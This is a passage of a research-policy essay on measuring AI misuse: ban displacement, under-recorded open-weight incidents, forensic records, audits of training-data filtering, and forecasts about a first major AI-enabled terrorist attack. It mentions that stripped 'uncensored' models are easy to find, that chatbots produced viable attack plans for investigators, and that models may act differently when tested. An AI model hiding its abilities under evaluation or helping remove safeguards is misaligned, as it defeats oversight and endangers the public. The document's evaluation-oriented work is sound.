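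A study that ignores users who move to other sites can make a ban look much more effective than it was. Researchers would need to follow people across sites, perhaps by matching usernames, or choose a comparison site that the banning site's users are unlikely to join. They would also need several months of data from before the ban, to check that the two sites had followed similar trends, and more than one site of each kind, since a single site can change for reasons unrelated to the ban.

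Danaher, Hersh and colleagues used parts of this design to study British piracy, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used parts of it to study deepfake forums. CivitAI's ban is a poor case to study in hindsight because a new law and the closure of a large deepfake site came within weeks of it. Before the next ban, a platform or payment company could tell researchers the date in confidence so they could start collecting data early. A lasting fall, after allowing for displacement, would favour platform moderation, while little or no fall would favour police work or safeguards in the next leading image generator.

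### Why incident counts miss open-weight misuse

After an attack that used a closed model, the developer can search its logs for the attacker's account and requests. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators may never learn which model it was, or that one was used at all, unless the attacker tells them or the police get the computer. This attribution problem makes open-weight misuse look rarer than it is.

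A simple correction shows how large the error could be:

true ratio of open to closed misuse = recorded ratio × (q_closed ÷ q_open)

Incident counts for open and closed models include only cases in which somebody identified and recorded the model, and nobody knows what share of cases that is for either type. In a hypothetical database with 200 incidents involving closed models and 20 involving open ones, open models make up 9% of the total. But if the model was identified and recorded in 20% of closed cases and 2% of open ones, there were 1,000 of each. A fall in recorded incidents is also hard to interpret, because stricter rules on closed models might have moved people to open ones, where incidents may be less likely to be recorded.

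Much of the evidence has this bias. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on criminal uses of AI-generated content remain limited, and their evidence of AI in real cyberattacks comes from analyses by AI companies. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. These collections can show what methods people used and whom they harmed, but they can't give reliable rates. They would be more useful if each entry recorded how investigators identified the model, for example from a company's logs, from a seized computer or by guessing.

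A computer seized by police may hold the model itself, add-ons, saved prompts and the images or code the model produced. But a prosecutor who already has the illegal images may not need to know which model made them, so police may have no reason to record it. Adding a few fields for this information to forensic forms would be an easy first step.

Lineage tools could then estimate which known model a seized file came from, even if somebody had renamed it. Across many cases, this would show what share of offenders started from a model whose developer had added safeguards, which is the coverage figure in the earlier formula. It wouldn't help when only an image or a piece of malicious code survives, and it wouldn't detect someone who used a model to plan an attack, gave up and deleted the files.

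### Asking offenders

Some gaps in these records can be filled only by asking people what they used. The most useful question is what they did the last time a model refused a request or became unavailable, because the share who finished the task with another model directly estimates displacement.

Some of these interviews have begun. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes talking to former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her they had begun using AI years earlier. Interviews like hers can reveal uses that no company has reported, but former members of one group can't represent terrorists in general or other people who misuse AI, such as teenagers who make deepfakes.

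Samples of convicted people are also biased toward users of services that AI companies can monitor, because some offenders were caught when a company reported them. Researchers could reduce this bias by analyzing those offenders separately from people caught through undercover work or a victim's complaint.

Two analyses of terrorism suggest that many offenders will use whatever is easiest. CSIS, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. The Combating Terrorism Center article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. If many offenders do use whatever is easiest, safeguards on a few popular models could cover a lot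 of attempts at misuse.

Models with their safeguards removed can be easy to get. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 of them on Hugging Face, and people can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Researchers should therefore survey users on whether they removed safeguards themselves or downloaded a model that someone else had stripped. If most downloaded one, taking down those copies would probably help more than making safeguards somewhat harder to strip. If most switched to another model within a day of being blocked, defences outside the model would look more useful.

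### Checking what developers actually did

Casper and colleagues counted the safeguards that developers described in their documents. An audit would examine the filter's code, the training data and the computing records, then test the finished model by tampering with it. If most developers already filter thoroughly but don't report it, a disclosure rule would reveal this but prevent little extra harm, and better methods would matter more. If most "filtering" is one crude blocklist, enforcing the use of existing methods would probably achieve more than inventing new ones.

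Auditors can't read all the training data, and a random sample can miss rare hazardous documents. If they check a million random documents and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. In a collection of 400 million documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, there could still be up to about 1,200 hazardous ones. Auditors should therefore also search for particular documents that the filter was supposed to remove.

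Outsiders have begun testing finished models from many developers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) covers companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. One test measures hazardous knowledge, so a correct answer counts against the model. Another checks whether models refuse legitimate security questions, which would be a sign that safeguards hinder defenders. Repeating the knowledge test after a standard fine-tuning attack would help show whether hazardous knowledge had been thoroughly removed or only suppressed.

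The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* separates a model's capability from its willingness to help. An audit of an open-weight model should report both, because willingness is easy to change by tampering. Auditors also have to allow for models that behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

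### Predictions about the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee, Juelich and their co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one might happen by cyber, biological or chemical means.

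In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explains that a major event means terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Some frontier AI laws use the same thresholds. Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

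That forecast is hard to disprove. An attack using a well-protected closed model would disprove it, but after a successful attack many people would say the model was poorly protected. Juelich reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, so by a strict standard perhaps no major chatbot is well protected. Independent raters could solve this by grading models' safeguards now, before anyone knows which model an attacker will use.

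If the forecast failed, the case for defences outside the model would strengthen, and open weights would look less like the main danger. What to conclude if it came true would depend on the details.

| What the attacker used | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A closed model with poor safeguards | Better filters and monitoring by its developer |
| An open model that still had the dangerous knowledge | Data filtering, or a rule that requires it |
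| An open model whose filter somebody had undone | Tamper resistance, or keeping such weights private |
| A stripped copy from a hosting site | Faster removal by distributors |
| Any of several equally useful models | Defences outside the model |

Investigators would also have to judge whether the attack would have succeeded without AI.

One attack shouldn't settle the argument. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that open models account for 70% or 30% of serious attacks. A single attack with an open model should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 70%, and three in a row should raise it to 93%. Foiled plots could provide more cases sooner, though police are more likely to foil careless attackers and those whose AI company reported them.
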